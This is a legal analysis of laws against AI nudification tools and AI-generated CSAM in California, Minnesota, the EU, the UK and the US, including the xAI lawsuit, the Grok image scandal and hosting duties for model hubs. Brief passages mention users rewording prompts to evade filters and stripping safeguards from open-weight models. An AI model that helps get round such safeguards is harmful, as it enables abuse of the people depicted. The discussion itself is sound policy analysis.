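Almost every state has some criminal rule on deepfakes, according to the IAPP (2026), a privacy professionals' association. A few states also make the providers of nudification tools liable.

California's AB 621, in force since January 2026, lets victims and public prosecutors sue. California Legislature's *Deepfake pornography* (2025) defines a deepfake pornography service as a website, app or other service whose primary purpose is to create digitally faked sexual material. Courts must presume that the operator of such a service knew the person depicted had not consented, unless the operator produces express written consent. A disclaimer telling users not to misuse the service is not a defence.

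The law also applies to companies that keep such a service running, which on a natural reading include web hosts and payment processors. If a victim or prosecutor sends one of these companies sufficient evidence and it doesn't stop supporting the service within 30 days, courts will presume that it knowingly facilitated or recklessly aided the abuse. Victims can claim between $1,500 and $50,000 without proving their losses, or up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice, and prosecutors can seek $25,000 to $50,000 per violation. The law is a practical way to act against a commercial site, but it is much less useful against a general-purpose image generator, which has a different primary purpose, or against individuals who swap add-on files.

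The Minnesota Legislature's *H.F.No. 1606* drops the purpose test. Anyone who owns or controls a website, program or other service must not allow users to "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person, meaning to add realistic intimate parts that the original did not show. The penalty is up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The ban has no exception for consent and does not require the operator to know what a user did, so one filter failure could be very expensive.

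It exempts tools that require the user's own "technical skill", defined as substantial individual skill and judgment in controlling the output. The exemption seems designed for photo-editing software. It might also cover an open-weight model that takes expertise to set up and direct, but probably not one packaged as a one-click app.

Musk's company xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok and its image generator, sued on 27 July 2026, five days before Minnesota's law took effect, arguing that it restricts free speech. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, agreed that the ban was far too broad but said he was not defending the apps. Civil-liberties advocates were not united against the bill, since the American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota had backed it in February in *HF 1606* (2026). Minnesota said it was responding to a "staggering amount"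 of CSAM from products like Grok Imagine, while xAI said the tool had rigorous protections.

A district judge refused to suspend Minnesota's law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026). On 2 October the Eighth Circuit put the ban on hold while the case continues, MPR News reported in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The courts have not yet decided whether a state may ban a tool because of what its users can make with it. A narrower law with a consent exception and a purpose test like California's would have a better chance of surviving.

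## The EU ban of December 2026 and what the laws require of sites that host models

US courts are considering whether a state may ban a tool because of what its users can make with it, but the European Union has already done so. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) adds two points to the list of prohibited practices in Article 5(1) of the AI Act. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers systems that generate or alter CSAM. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may place such a system on the EU market, put it into service or use it, though conditions narrow the ban considerably.

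### The Grok affair

The regulation began as a package to simplify the AI Act, and the European Commission's proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes. In late December xAI gave Grok, which is built into X, a new image-editing feature. People quickly used it to make sexual images of real women and girls. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) cites an estimate by AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, of at least 6,700 sexual images over 5 and 6 January alone.

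The Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. But it conceded in March that no EU law prohibited AI systems capable of generating CSAM or deepfake nudes. France and Spain had been pressing for a ban, and Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the whole package unless it included one. The European Parliament approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

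The ban would not have covered all the Grok images that caused the scandal. While the text was still being negotiated, Seck and Maier (2026) pointed out in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* that many of the images showed women in bikinis. The final version does not cover partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts.

### When a provider breaks the ban

One of the Parliament's negotiators, Michael McNamara, called the result "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. That is accurate for apps built for that purpose. A provider breaks the ban if generating the prohibited material is the system's intended purpose, which under the AI Act depends largely on the provider's own instructions and advertising. To comply, a site that sells an "undressing" tool would need a reliable way to collect and demonstrate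 the consent of the people depicted, not just a filter for celebrities.

A general image generator breaks the ban only if it meets two conditions. Its design, training or features must make the abusive output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification". It must also lack reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that output and correct observed or reported misuse. The regulation's recitals, which explain the rules but are not rules, suggest cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and output, and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A provider with adequate safeguards is therefore not liable just because someone once got past them.

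The regulation doesn't define "significant technical modification". The term surely covers retraining a model on abuse images but not rewording a prompt to evade a filter. Loading a ready-made add-on file is harder to classify, because it changes what the model can do but takes only a few clicks in common software. If courts decide that this isn't significant, developers of open image models will need safeguards that still work when users load add-on files made by others, and anyone with the weights can usually remove such safeguards.

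*Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a brief for the rights group AlgorithmWatch, asked lawmakers to hold the person who removes a model's safeguards liable, not the original developer. The final text moves toward this position by calling for corrective measures only where they are reasonable given how the provider released the system, with open-source releases as an example. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) argued that the rules should also cover the misuse of open-weight models.

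The ban on *use* applies to a "deployer" who uses a system to make the prohibited material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, therefore overstates the ban's scope by reporting that it covers anyone who uses an app this way. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home is subject to national criminal law rather than the AI Act.

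### Fines and the first days of enforcement

The maximum fine under Article 99 of the AI Act is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the lower of the two applies. A nudification business with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000, which is a weak deterrent in a trade with many small operators.

Under the European Union's regulation, "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small and medium-sized category, get the lower figure only for fines under paragraphs 4 and 5 of Article 99. They do not get it for prohibited practices, which are fined under paragraph 3. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) describes this correctly, but Cuatrecasas' summary suggests that they always get the lower figure.

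National authorities enforce the ban together with the Commission's AI Office, which oversees systems built into very large platforms, such as Grok on X. The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban began and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so companies must comply before they have final guidance. It also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps from spreading through their services, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban began. One day is too short to judge the law, but many of these sites are outside the EU. The AI Act applies to foreign providers that supply the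 EU market, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, but collecting a fine from an anonymous provider would be difficult.

### Whether the ban covers a weights file

The ban applies to AI systems, and a weights file on its own probably isn't one. The AI Act's recitals treat a model as a component that becomes a system only when somebody adds further parts, such as a user interface. An add-on file is even further from being a system, since it does nothing until a user loads it into a larger model. The UK offence avoids this difficulty by covering any "thing", including information in electronic form.

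A person who packages weights with software and an interface offers a system. A model hub that lets visitors run uploaded models on its own servers, as Civitai has done with its image generator, probably does too. The hub would then need its own safeguards for that part of its business.

A hub also probably does not "place on the market" the files it stores. The phrase means supplying a system in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The uploader fits that description better than the hub. But a hobbyist who gives files away may not be engaged in commercial activity, in which case nobody has placed the files on the market. On this reading, much of the free exchange of add-on files that the Oxford researchers counted is outside the ban.

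A second EU law may fill part of the gap. In June 2026, negotiators agreed on a revised directive on child sexual abuse that covers AI systems "specifically designed or adapted to produce CSAM", according to *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an article by INHOPE, the international association of abuse-reporting hotlines. The directive still needs formal adoption, and each member state must then write it into national law. If the final text also says "systems", the same argument about bare files will arise again.

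### UK rules for hosts

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* inserts section 46B(6), a hosting exemption, into the Sexual Offences Act. A host commits no offence by storing a CSA image-generator for an independent user if it did not know what the file was when the user uploaded it, and promptly removed it or disabled access on finding out. The Act does not say how many hours "promptly" allows.

This protection for hosts is more generous than the defence for individuals, which they lose if they had "cause to suspect" what they possessed. A site with a million files always has some cause to suspect that a few are illegal, so under the stricter test it would have to inspect everything or risk prosecution. The drawback is that a host benefits from not checking its files, although English courts often treat deliberately ignoring the obvious as knowledge.

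The exemption covers storing files, but a hub that promotes a file on its front page or runs it for customers does more than store it.

The offence has limited force against foreign companies. For acts done abroad, section 46B(7) extends it to bodies formed under UK law but not to an American company with American servers. Prosecutors could argue that a US hosting site supplies a file *in* England when someone there downloads it, but no court has ruled on this.

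A separate offence in the same Act, with a maximum sentence of ten years, covers people who run or moderate an internet service intending to facilitate child sexual abuse. It fits those who run a forum set up for offenders, but not those who run a general hub and moderate it badly, because they lack that intention.

The Online Safety Act 2023 is more useful against mainstream foreign hubs because it applies to any user-to-user service with sufficient links to the UK. These services must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps against it and remove it swiftly once aware of it. Ofcom can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Sample images that are CSAM clearly trigger these duties. The Act defines content to include data of any kind, so a model file can count too, but the strongest duties apply to it only if section 46A is on the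 Act's list of priority offences. Shultz and colleagues report that newly enacted UK rules also set a 48-hour limit for removing AI-made intimate images.

### US rules for hosts

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It blocks most civil suits and state laws that would hold hosts liable for users' uploads. A woman who sued a hub for storing an add-on file of her likeness would probably lose on this ground. Her case would be stronger if the hub had generated pictures of her on its own servers, because Section 230 does not protect a service that helped create the content.

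Section 230 has an exception for federal criminal law, so a hub that knowingly keeps CSAM online can be prosecuted. The exception does little about models because distributing one is not a federal crime. Another federal statute requires services to report apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know of it, but expressly does not require them to search for it.

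A hub is probably also a covered platform under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Civitai, where users post pictures next to the models that made them, easily fits the definition of a forum for users' content. Hugging Face, which hosts mostly code, datasets and models, is a less obvious case. The Act's 48-hour removal duty applies only to intimate images, so it doesn't require either site to remove a model.

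### EU rules for hosts

Under the DSA, a host is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it acts "expeditiously" once it finds out. Every host, however small, must give people a way to report such content. A report counts as knowledge if a diligent host could tell from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the content is illegal. Governments may not impose a general obligation on hosts to monitor uploads. The AI Act leaves these rules in place.

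Shultz and colleagues consider these rules inadequate for small sites. They searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with such material. Only eight had manipulated images live on a site. Twenty-two appeared on "gateway" pages that placed a portrait or biography beside a link to a nudification tool. The DSA's duty to assess and reduce risks applies only to the largest platforms, so sites like these need only respond to reports, with no fixed deadline.

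CSAM is illegal throughout the EU, but the law on sexual deepfakes of adults still differs between countries. Germany, for example, had no specific offence when AlgorithmWatch wrote *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence*. An EU directive will require all member states to criminalise publishing such deepfakes from 2027.

### One upload under three sets of laws

Suppose a user uploads an add-on file to a US-based hub on a Monday. The description says it makes sexual images of a particular real child, and the realistic sample images are CSAM. The hub knows nothing of this until it receives a clear report on Saturday. The table assumes that section 46A is in force and the uploader lives in the place named.

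| | Add-on file | Sample images |
|---|---|---|
| **UK: uploader** | Guilty of making or adapting it before Monday, and of supplying or offering it from Monday | Guilty of making them before Monday, and of distributing them from Monday |
| **UK: hub** | No offence before Saturday; possible offence afterwards if it does not remove the file promptly and an English court has jurisdiction | Must remove them swiftly from Saturday under the Online Safety Act |
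| **US: uploader** | No federal offence, unless prosecutors can prove aiding and abetting | Guilty of federal CSAM offences from the time of making or possessing them |
| **US: hub** | No federal duty to remove it | From Saturday, must report them and commits a crime by knowingly keeping them up |
| **EU: uploader** | Probably outside the AI Act ban if sharing as a hobby; national law may apply | Guilty under national law |
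| **EU: hub** | Must act expeditiously from Saturday if the file is illegal content | Must act expeditiously from Saturday |

If Saturday's report is a valid request from the child's parent, the TAKE IT DOWN Act also requires the hub to remove the images by Monday.

The outcome would be different if the hub were told only that the file "looks dodgy". That would give the hub cause to suspect, which is not knowledge under section 46B(6), and a diligent host could not tell from such a report that the file was illegal.

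If the person depicted is an adult woman, the UK uploader instead commits the offence covering intimate-image generators. In the US, publishing the samples can be a crime under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but a stranger's report does not trigger the 48-hour removal deadline.

The sample images matter most in the US. If an uploader attaches only ordinary clothed portraits, federal law does not require the hub to remove anything, even though the file works the same whichever images are attached.

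### What the hubs themselves prohibit

Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual content that involves minors, is made to harass people, or is made without the consent of those shown. Civitai long had similar rules but allowed models of real people as long as nobody used them for sexual images on the site. In May 2025 it banned all models and images of real people, citing new laws, including the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and the demands of payment companies. Its card processor was withdrawing over explicit content at about the same time. No US law required Civitai to delete the models, so commercial pressure probably did more than any statute to bring about the ban. In July 2025 the site also blocked visitors from the UK, blaming the burden of the Online Safety Act.

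The technology news site 404 Media reported in July 2025 that after the Civitai ban, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's written rules did not stop them, because moderators have little to act on when a file has a neutral name and no explicit samples.

### Whether hubs should have to screen uploads

Hubs are the easiest place to interrupt the distribution of these models, because they can automatically check a file's name, tags and sample pictures before publishing it. Civitai's report of blocking CSAM models suggests that some screening is practical. Requiring it would also stop hosts from benefiting, by not checking, from exemptions for those that don't know what they host. Shultz and colleagues want hosts, app stores and payment providers to have a duty of due diligence and to be liable if they fail to prevent abuse.

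One objection to requiring sites to inspect every upload is that it would breach the DSA's rule against general monitoring unless lawmakers changed that rule. In the US, if the government forced a company to search users' files, a defendant could argue that the company was acting for the government and needed a warrant, and a judge might exclude the evidence. Screening would also burden volunteer-run hubs more than large companies, and determined users could move to peer-to-peer networks.

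The weights are the hardest thing to screen. Hashing catches only exact copies of known abusive models. A hub could learn more by running a suspect model, but any CSAM the model produced would be illegal unless the law made an exception for the test. The UK's testing power can provide an exception only for organisations that ministers authorise. The EU ban allows testing where national law provides a defence, so the legality of testing may differ between member states. US federal law has no general exemption for companies that generate CSAM to test a model. A hub can test separately whether a model produces adult nudity and whether it produces images of children, but it would then have to guess whether the model can combine the two.

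A sensible law would therefore not require hosting sites to run suspect models while such tests remain illegal. Sites could instead check descriptions, tags and sample images, block known files, and examine an account's other uploads after removing one. This would miss careful uploaders, but files that nobody can identify from their descriptions are also harder for customers to find.
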